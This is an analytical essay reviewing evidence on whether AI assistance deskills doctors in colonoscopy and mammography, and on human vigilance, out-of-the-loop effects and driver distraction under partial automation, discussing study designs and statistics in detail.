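Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Together they performed 5,013.

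The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, rather than the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national registry uses the polyp measure because it needs no laboratory result, although it depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size.

The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. None of these differences was statistically significant. The table lists the six doctors separately under arbitrary letters, with the number of examinations in brackets.

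| Experienced doctor | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.1% (216) | 34.3% (213) | 28.5% (260) |
| B | 37.3% (83) | 35.0% (103) | 38.3% (107) |
| C | 11.6% (95) | 13.0% (100) | 9.4% (117) |
| D | 28.6% (325) | 20.5% (312) | 25.1% (255) |
| E | 14.3% (91) | 22.0% (100) | 27.7% (47) |
| F | 29.4% (265) | 31.9% (260) | 31.3% (259) |

Three doctors' polyp detection rates ended lower than they began, and three ended higher. Pedersen and colleagues describe these doctors as having "deskilled" or "upskilled", but none of the six changes is individually statistically significant. Doctor E's rate almost doubled, but this is based on 13 successful examinations in each phase. The lasting differences between doctors are much larger than any change that AI could have caused. Doctor B found polyps about three times as often as doctor C throughout, perhaps partly because they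 saw different patients.

The inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and in 39.5% while they had it, an adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). They probably kept less than half of this gain after the AI was removed. Their rate in that last phase was 36.3%, but three of the seven doctors, all with low rates from the start, performed only 56 of its 476 examinations, so the doctors with higher rates counted for more in the average. When the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

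Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. If doctors' rates were rising for other reasons, such as experience or better equipment, that rise could have hidden a small loss. This matters less for the experienced doctors, whose examinations in the first and last phases were only about ten months apart on average.

### Three years with AI in half the rooms

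A hospital in Yokohama, Japan, came closer to having a comparison group. It installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms with and without it (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, *Endoscopy*, 2025). The researchers enrolled 5,717 patients from 2021 to 2023. They then paired patients from the two kinds of room who were similar in age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation, which left 4,712. The study included 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026).

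The researchers called doctors high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived, and low detectors otherwise. They kept a running tally of each group's successes and failures to see whether performance drifted above or below a set standard. In the rooms without AI, high detectors improved over the three years, and low detectors showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unassisted detection did not decline.

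The result for the low detectors is weaker than it sounds. In an earlier conference report on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) state that this group's tally stayed between the limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance, so it doesn't establish either. The high detectors' improvement is clearer, but it may not be due to AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve over three years anyway, and that this could mask a loss.

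The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. It notes that the study took place at one hospital and that developers of the AI system were among its authors. But its contrast with the Polish study is misleading, because it says the decline there occurred especially among less experienced doctors after AI was withdrawn. All the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced, and their clinics were still using AI.

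In the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres and above, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter in *Endoscopy* suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones, which would be an error made while AI is running, not a loss of skill. But an experienced doctor is unlikely to overlook so many invasive cancers because of the boxes AI draws on the screen, so the rooms without AI may instead have received sicker patients, despite the matching. That would make detection without AI look better than it was, although a stable difference between the rooms wouldn't by itself create an improvement over time.

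### How far the results conflict

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio between the phases before and after AI was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a smaller loss. An odds ratio of 0.69 would lower the Norwegian rate from 28.3% to about 21.4%, and one of 0.76 would lower it to about 23.1%. The Norwegian data are therefore consistent with a loss of up to about five percentage points, which would matter a good deal to patients.

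The Polish estimate is also uncertain, and its interval overlaps the Norwegian one between 0.76 and 0.89. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that, if AI had exactly the same effect in both countries, estimates at least this far apart would still occur about 7% of the time. The figures are consistent with a modest decline in both countries or a decline in Poland alone, so a significant result in Poland and a non-significant one in Norway don't show that the doctors reacted differently.

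The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors got credit for an adenoma of any size, while the Norwegian measure ignored everything below 5 millimetres. AI mostly helps with small growths. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. If doctors come to rely on the software for tiny adenomas, they will probably miss those first when it is off. A loss of that kind would lower the Polish measure and could leave the Norwegian one unchanged. (It would also do patients less harm, because tiny adenomas seldom become cancer.)

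Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the timing. The Polish doctors still had AI for some examinations when researchers measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. A doctor who alternates between working with and without AI may search as if the software were there even when it isn't. Old habits may return once the AI is gone for good, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary. For the experienced Norwegians, the examinations after removal took place about four months later on average than those with AI, so a decline that lasted only a few weeks would have been hard to detect.

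The Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation well. Its hospital had AI in half of its rooms for three years, so its doctors also had AI for some patients and not others, yet their detection without AI did not decline. Continued exposure therefore doesn't always cause a decline. The Japanese doctors may have been more practised at switching between working with and without AI, or the decline may come early and have been obscured when three years of results were combined.

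The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, because AI had not helped them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software and used it less effectively. Some disliked its sound signal, and its false marks could be tiring. People who pay little attention to a tool have less reason to change how they work. A fairer test of dependence would be to take AI away from experienced doctors who clearly find more with it.

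### Lost skill or less searching

Skills usually fade because people stop using them, but the Polish doctors, who had decades of experience, continued to perform colonoscopies without AI throughout the three months. Pilots in the 1971 experiment lost some of their skills after four months without flying. It would be surprising if the doctors lost the ability to recognise an adenoma so quickly while they were still looking for adenomas without help every week.

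It is more plausible that the doctors changed how they searched. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", and Romańczyk attributed it partly to overreliance on AI, according to Fortune (2025). A doctor used to boxes on the screen may scan the lining less actively, or look less often at its edges, and still recognise every adenoma they look at.

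Eye movements offer some support. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 people, 11 of them experienced, watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes drawn by AI and once without. They pressed a button when they saw a polyp, and most wore eye-tracking glasses.

With AI, participants' eyes travelled a median of 233 centimetres per video, compared with 249 without it. In videos without a polyp, where people had to keep searching, the distance fell more, from 369 to 330 centimetres. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants were waiting for the software's box to appear, which saves effort but risks missing a polyp that the software also misses. In this experiment, though, they found a median of 16 out of 17 polyps with or without AI. They were no faster with AI either, taking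 about 3 seconds to find a polyp, although the software marked polyps in 1.16 seconds. They did mistake normal lining for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos with AI and four without.

The participants also could not steer the camera. In a real examination, a doctor who looks around less may leave whole folds unexamined, which an experiment using video can't detect. More importantly, the experiment measured where people looked while AI was on. The Polish explanation requires the habit to continue after AI is turned off, which Troya and colleagues did not test. Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands has recorded doctors' gaze during live colonoscopies with AI, according to its registry entry for *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI )Assisted Polyp Detection*. It apparently hasn't published the results.

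Other evidence suggests that a change of gaze could explain a fall as large as the Polish one. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial with 18 endoscopists. A device tracked their eyes and guided their gaze towards the outer parts of the screen. With guidance, they found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% without it, although they spent about the same time looking. Their ability to recognise an adenoma is very unlikely to have improved so suddenly. If directing the gaze outwards can raise detection by 14 percentage points, a drift back towards the centre could plausibly lower it by six. As in the Polish study, there was no clear difference in the detection of advanced adenomas. However, the doctors knew when they had guidance and may have tried harder because of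 it.

Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by testing the same doctors on a set of difficult videos before they start using AI and again some months later, with instructions to find every polyp. If the doctors did equally well both times while their detection rate in the clinic fell, they would have kept the skill but changed how they used it. None of the three studies included such a test.

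A missed adenoma is equally dangerous to the patient whether the doctor has lost skill or searched less carefully, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy and for judging AI. A doctor who has lost skill needs training, while one who searches less may need only a reminder, feedback on withdrawal time or a device that guides the gaze. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether some trials overstate AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison group already used AI elsewhere and searched less carefully without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

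### Trainees and radiologists

Doctors who train with AI risk never developing the skill themselves, which is called never-skilling. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a pooled analysis of randomised trials, found that AI helps these doctors detect more adenomas while they are using it. None of the trials tested them later without AI, so the trials don't show whether trainees had learned anything.

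The Norwegian study did test this, and its inexperienced doctors performed about as well in the last phase as in the first. AI helped them while they used it but apparently didn't teach them to do better without it. It is unclear whether AI also held them back. Their examinations in the last phase came about 17 months after those in the first, and one might expect junior doctors to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, then using it slowed their progress, even though their scores never fell. But they may already have levelled off. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after an initial training period of 300 colonoscopies. Only a comparison with juniors who trained without AI could show which explanation is right.

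Troya and colleagues describe one way AI might impede learning. In earlier research, endoscopists who looked more at a U-shaped region along the bottom of the screen found more polyps. Trainees who learn to wait for the AI to draw boxes around possible polyps may never develop that viewing habit.

Some researchers report that doctors learn while using AI. *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) covers software that classifies polyps a doctor has already found, rather than software that helps find them. Thirty doctors in Montreal classified 2,855 polyps over about four years, using AI for 44% of them, and a laboratory supplied the correct answers. The odds of a correct answer rose by 3.4% a month with AI and by 1.1% a month without it, though the increase without AI was not statistically significant.

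Oleksiw and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may improve doctors' skills. But the doctors improved faster only when AI was helping them, so they may simply have learned when to trust it. The unassisted results are the better test of skill, and they show no sign of a decline. However, they come from all 30 doctors, including 12 who never used AI in the study, so they can't show what happened to the doctors who relied on AI most.

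Comparable studies in radiology are scarce. In *Upskilling or deskilling* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight trainee radiologists rated lung damage from Covid-19 on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the process. Despite its title, the study appears to compare these three conditions, not unassisted performance before and after a period of working with AI. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 for research on diagnosis with AI and found only one study of unassisted performance after exposure to AI, the Polish one. That search was not meant to be exhaustive and missed both the Norwegian and the Japanese studies, so it may have missed work in radiology too.

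A before-and-after study would be easier in radiology than in colonoscopy. Each colonoscopy happens only once and patients differ, so the Polish result depends heavily on who the patients were. Radiologists, however, can read stored scans for which the diagnosis is already known. A hospital could test its radiologists on matched sets of these scans, without AI, before it installs the software and every few months afterwards. Neither the season nor the mix of patients would then affect the scores.

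## Can people keep their attention on a machine that rarely fails?

Experts who keep their skills can still fail as supervisors if they aren't paying attention when the machine goes wrong. In laboratory tests, people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within half an hour. When a machine also makes the decisions, people tend to understand the situation less well and recover more slowly if it breaks down. Trials with cars that steer themselves suggest that many new users watch closely at first but less closely within weeks. But most participants in this research were students or ordinary drivers, and licensed nuclear operators didn't show the same problems in one test.

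### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people on radar watch missed signals. He built a simple imitation of the job, in which a pointer moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally took a double step. Participants watched it for two hours and reported each double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

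*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares early results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, people detected about 85% of the signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to a little above 50%.

Mackworth found the same decline when people listened for sounds. A half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

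People are worse at detecting events that happen rarely. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%, and participants caught a smaller proportion of the larger disks when they were rarer. Even 2% is far higher than an autopilot's failure rate, so a supervisor's task may be harder in this respect than the laboratory task.

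### Three ways to miss a signal

An observer may miss a signal because it has become harder to distinguish from everything else, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. The observer may also see the signal as clearly as before but want stronger evidence before reporting it. Researchers separate these two causes by counting false alarms as well as correct reports. An observer who wants stronger evidence makes fewer of both, whereas one who has lost sensitivity makes fewer correct reports without a matching fall in false alarms.

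Two of the first studies to use this method, both from 1963, had different results. Broadbent and Gregory found only greater reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, most reviewers thought that reluctance explained much of the decline and that sensitivity fell mainly when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies.

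*The vigilance decrement* questions that result, partly because observers in many studies raised so few false alarms that their sensitivity is hard to estimate. The review also points to a third cause: people stop paying attention for a while. Someone who daydreams for five minutes reports nothing, so both correct reports and false alarms fall. In the statistics, this looks like a mixture of reluctance to report and lost sensitivity, even though the person can still recognise the signal as well as before. The Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate may likewise reflect less searching rather than lost skill.

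The causes need different remedies. An employer could make supervisors less reluctant to raise an alarm by making it clear that false alarms are acceptable, and a better display could make signals easier to tell apart. Neither would help much if the supervisor were thinking about something else.

### Too little to do or too much effort

There are two main explanations for why attention fails. The underload explanation is that watching is too dull to occupy the mind, so attention drifts to other thoughts. The depletion explanation is that watching is hard work, because the observer has to judge without a pause whether each event is a signal, and this uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers.

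If underload causes the decline in performance, a more varied or demanding task should help, and people should report more unrelated thoughts as the watch goes on. If depletion causes it, a more demanding task should make the decline steeper, and only rest should restore performance.

Mackworth's telephone call fits underload better, because a conversation interrupts the monotony but gives the mind little rest. The benefit of feedback also fits underload better, because feedback adds interest while giving the observer more to process. His half-hour break fits both explanations. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, but such a short pause could relieve either boredom or fatigue. Encouragement failed, which suggests that people can't keep their attention from drifting just by wanting to.

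The effects of event pace give the depletion account some support. See and colleagues found that faster events produced a much larger loss of sensitivity when people compared physical features, such as brightness, with a standard they had to remember, and when they looked for a particular letter or digit with everything they needed in front of them. But in two other kinds of task, the loss was slightly smaller at a faster pace, which a simple depletion account doesn't predict.

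Both processes probably occur, and the mix depends on the task. The psychologist Michael Posner suggested in 1975 that a rapid stream of similar events dulls the brain's response to them, while a slow one lowers general alertness. An autopilot produces few events in cruise flight, so underload seems the greater danger. The way the 747 pilots' thoughts wandered while on autopilot is consistent with this. A person who screens hundreds of alerts an hour is more likely to suffer from depletion.

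To test directly whether underload or depletion is the cause, researchers could interrupt people at random moments to ask what they are thinking about, and include some signals that anyone looking would notice. If underload is the cause, people should miss even these obvious signals, mostly while thinking about something unrelated. If depletion is the cause, they should miss more of the difficult signals as time passes, even while thinking about the task.

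### Watching without deciding

A supervisor who notices a failure must then work out what is going on and act. People who have lost track of what an automated system is doing intervene slowly or badly, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Kiris studied this with a navigation task in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose routes with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a decision. The experiment compared five ways of dividing the work between the person and the system.

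| Level | What the program did | What was left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing | Choosing and acting |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Choosing and acting |
| Consensual | Chose an option and carried it out if the person agreed | Agreeing or refusing |
| Monitored | Chose an option and carried it out unless the person objected | Vetoing |
| Full automation | Chose an option and carried it out | Watching |

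Decision support is assistance, the consensual level is approval, and the last two levels are monitoring. The researchers also measured situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

When the program failed, participants had to choose a route themselves. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. Before the failure, they had taken in the basic facts on the display but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the decision. These effects were smaller at the intermediate levels of automation, which left people some control.

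Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance and too much trust in the program, and concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely. A person choosing a route has to compare the options and work out what each fact implies, while someone watching a program choose can see the same facts without doing that work. Similarly, people in memory experiments remember words they have produced better than words they have only read. If this explanation is right, keeping a supervisor's eyes on the screen won't solve the problem, because the participants knew what was on it.

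Later experiments gave mixed results. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task, sharing the work with automation in various ways. Their awareness tended to be higher with more automation, and their recovery after failures showed no consistent relation to it.

### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

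For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, and correlated the rankings, with possible values from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (0.51) and worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34). It also went with lower situation awareness (−0.29). The team treated two conditions as equal unless they differed significantly, so the correlations show the direction of the effect but not how much performance changed.

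The harm appeared greatest when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. By that criterion, software that drafts a radiation plan is riskier than software that marks a polyp, which is fairly safe. However, only two of these experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group, so the idea that this boundary matters is a promising hypothesis at best.

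Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students, and only three tested people with expertise in the task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) therefore tested the prediction on professionals. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, while a computerised system did varying amounts of the work. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear.

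Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested whether automation helps people deal with a fault in the plant, not what happens when they lose the automation. During the test, a valve in the simulated plant did not close, but the computerised system that helped the crews kept working. The measure of awareness was also unusual, because it asked operators which plant readings were important but not what those readings currently were. Each condition had only eight crews, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

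In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the valve is strong if the question is what happens when automation breaks down. But supervisors also have to deal with faults in the plant or aircraft while the automation still works, and the crews in the study showed no sign of doing this worse with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work.

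### A month in a Volvo

Partial driving automation steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, so researchers can use it to observe people as they become supervisors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Volvo S90 cars to volunteers for a month. Each car's Pilot Assist system kept it in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. Cameras recorded when drivers handled a phone, adjusted the car's controls or took both hands off the wheel.

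IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show such signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. The researchers later found errors in their video coding and recoded all of the Volvo footage. The corrected figure is more than three times as likely.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed the data from those ten drivers as group A and added two new groups, B and C. The table shows the share of their time on motorways and similar roads that drivers spent on activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. It also gives the total hours each group drove with Pilot Assist.

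| Group | Weeks | Distracted in manual driving | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but later they were more distracted. This fits the idea that people supervise a new machine carefully until they trust it. But the later figures come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total, and those in group B for little more than half an hour. Group A's odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 3.28 times as high in those weeks as in the first two, but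 even this increase isn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 11.2).

The change in steering was clearer in group A. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two, which is still less than four minutes an hour. The odds of having both hands off rose almost tenfold. (IIHS gives 17 times for the same comparison, but in the later analysis the figure of about 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks.) Group B drivers almost never let go of the wheel. Over time, they handled phones and screens less but spent far more time eating, grooming or reaching for things.

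Group C looked distracted from the start. By then, Volvo had updated the system to keep steering in more places, and the researchers had changed the drivers' training to emphasise its benefits. They had also recruited group C by a different rule, and its members drove more. Any of these changes could explain the difference. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the published version of the analysis, Reagan and colleagues suggest that extensive driving on roads where the system works well led to the quicker change. In its first two weeks, group C used Pilot Assist for more than ten times as long as group A. Its drivers may also have been cautious at first, but only for a few days, which a two-week average would hide.

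Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they used it mostly on quiet, straight roads, where it is easier to eat or pick up a phone, they would look more distracted with it on even if it had no effect on them. This is probably not the full explanation, because drivers also chose when to use adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver, and the changes in their behaviour with it were smaller and less consistent.

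It is unclear how much danger the extra distraction created. Reagan and colleagues point out that looking away briefly should be safer in a car that keeps its lane than in one that doesn't. But drivers who feel supported may look away so much more often that this benefit disappears, and nobody has established which effect is larger.

### Learning the reminders

Many cars now give reminders when a driver seems inattentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation adapted to these reminders during a month with Tesla's Autopilot.

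The drivers responded to reminders faster as the weeks went by, so fewer reminders escalated to stronger warnings. But they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and the system issued more first reminders per mile. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how the warning sequence worked and fitted other activities around it.

The reminders therefore changed behaviour, though not entirely as intended. Drivers learned to react to the reminder, which is easier than watching the road and requires no understanding of the traffic. Responses also varied widely. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car shut off Autopilot for the rest of a trip, while ten drivers never had this happen.

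The number of reminders is only a rough measure of attention. The cars in this study measured engagement by steering wheel movements, and in about half of the ordinary cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared. The recordings of where drivers looked are better evidence that their attention shifted.

### Reaction tests in Utah

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, tested attention more directly. Thirty drivers aged 18 to 55, all new to vehicle automation, each drove one of five cars both manually and with partial automation on two stretches of motorway, one more demanding than the other. As they drove, they responded to a simple signal that appeared repeatedly, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain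 activity. Slow responses suggest that driving is taking up more of a person's attention. The drivers then commuted in the cars for six to eight weeks and repeated the tests.

The reaction tests suggested that drivers at first had to work harder with automation than without it. Automation did not seem to lull them immediately, which resembles the early caution of Volvo groups A and B. After the weeks of practice, drivers devoted less attention to driving with automation, but only on the easier road. The brain recordings did not show the same pattern and distinguished less clearly between the driving conditions.

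The reaction tests are hard to interpret. A driver who responds slowly may be watching the road closely, as Strayer and colleagues suggest, or may be busy working out what the car is doing. Both would take up attention, but only watching the road would help the driver notice a hazard. The participants also knew researchers were testing them during these drives, which may have made them more careful than they were on the way to work.

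Video from the commutes showed some of the same relaxation as the Volvo trials. Over time, drivers received more warnings from the cars and took up more activities besides driving. In surveys, they said they had become more comfortable not monitoring the system closely. But these other activities increased about as much when the automation was off, so Strayer and colleagues think drivers may have just grown used to the car. Group C also became more distracted in manual driving over the month, which fits that explanation. In group B, however, distraction rose only with automation, so familiarity with the car can't explain all of the Volvo results.

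The Utah team designed its study to allow for differences in road, weather and traffic, which gives its comparison of automated and manual driving an advantage over Volvo's. Its drivers also used automation more than 70% of the time, whereas the Volvo drivers drove manually for most of the month. But the Utah participants used five different cars, which may have hidden a change that occurred with only some systems. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the wider literature as similarly mixed on how hard drivers have to work and how often they look away. The evidence that people relax as they gain experience seems fairly good, but it is less certain that automation is the cause.

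### Seconds to take over

A distracted driver may still prevent a crash by taking over quickly enough. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to resume control. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after a warning by sound or vibration, and when they had practised a takeover earlier in the same experiment.

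At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in three seconds. Many of the experiments also helped drivers by telling them when to take over. Partial driving automation may give no warning, because it can steer towards an obstacle without detecting that anything is wrong. Reagan and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwarz and others in which drivers took up other activities and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, although the researchers had told them to stay alert for one.

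Takeover time usually measures how soon a driver brakes or steers, which may be before the driver understands the situation. A driver can grab the wheel within seconds and still choose the wrong manoeuvre. Similarly, participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment could see the facts but needed longer to work out what to do with them. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to understand the situation before they took control.

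### From drivers to professionals

Few of the drivers in the road trials would count as experts. They had about an hour and a half of training, supervised the car alone and faced no professional penalty for eating at the wheel. Airline pilots work in pairs, must pass regular tests, and follow procedures that require them to check instruments and tell each other what they see. At cruising altitude, they also usually have more time to respond than a driver in traffic. These differences should make professionals better supervisors than the Volvo drivers.

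There are also reasons to expect the same weaknesses in professionals. The vigilance decrement appears in tasks so simple that expertise could hardly help, and the 747 pilots' thoughts wandered while the autopilot was flying, even though researchers were watching them. If people relax because the machine keeps working, a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours has had more opportunity to relax than a driver in a one-month trial. Safety drivers, who are paid to watch over automated cars, would be a closer comparison than car owners, but none of these trials included them.

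The findings apply best to long periods of monitoring when little happens, such as cruise flight or a quiet shift in a control room. They apply less well to a clinician who approves treatment plans, because each plan arrives as a separate case and requires a response. The clinician is unlikely to miss a plan, but may look at it without working out independently whether it is right.

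## Do supervisors still form their own judgments?

Experiments suggest that seeing a machine's answer can keep doctors from judging a case independently. Wrong answers mislead experienced doctors as well as beginners, and radiologists find fewer of the cancers that their software leaves unmarked. Doctors also seem to reject advice that would have improved their decisions. However, most of this evidence comes from tests in which machines make far more errors than they do in real work. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support led to more detected cancers.

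### Complacency and bias

People who supervise an automated system may check it less than its error rate warrants, which is called automation complacency. They may also show automation bias, following the system's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence themselves. Researchers mostly treated these as separate problems until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a pilot who is busy on the radio looks at the autopilot less. Automation bias can occur without a second task, as when a radiologist with one scan and plenty of time starts from the system's answer.

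Automation bias and complacency also tend to follow different machine errors. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure of a decision aid after a run of correct advice. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. By this distinction, a doctor who diagnoses cancer because software marked healthy tissue shows automation bias, and one who overlooks a tumour because the software left it unmarked shows complacency. The distinction is unclear in practice, since a doctor may take an unmarked scan as advice that the patient is healthy. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore explain both with a single model based on attention.

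### How an answer on the screen changes the search

AI support can change where experts look. In a Dutch experiment that Technology Networks describes, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing breast cancer, while a device tracked their eyes. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that with AI support, they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. This is a sensible way to save effort as long as the software marks the right places, but a cancer it fails to mark may lie in the areas they now examine less.

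Experts can also stop searching early when the system gives them an answer, because it gives them a reason to think there is nothing left to find. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases on their own and, six weeks later, the same cases with commercial AI software. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these on their own but only 39% with the software.

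Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, concludes from the eye-tracking data that "the visual search itself contracted" (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*), but the contraction was small. On the cancers the software missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6%. The share of these cancers that readers found fell by about 45% with AI, so the reduced search is unlikely to be the main cause. More likely, readers looked at many of the tumours and judged them harmless because the software had not marked them.

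The readers may also have become less willing to call women back in general. Every reader worked without AI first, and no group read the cases twice without it. In the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, readers cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. If they had followed the marks, that figure should have fallen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case with three marks, none with a suspicion score above 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

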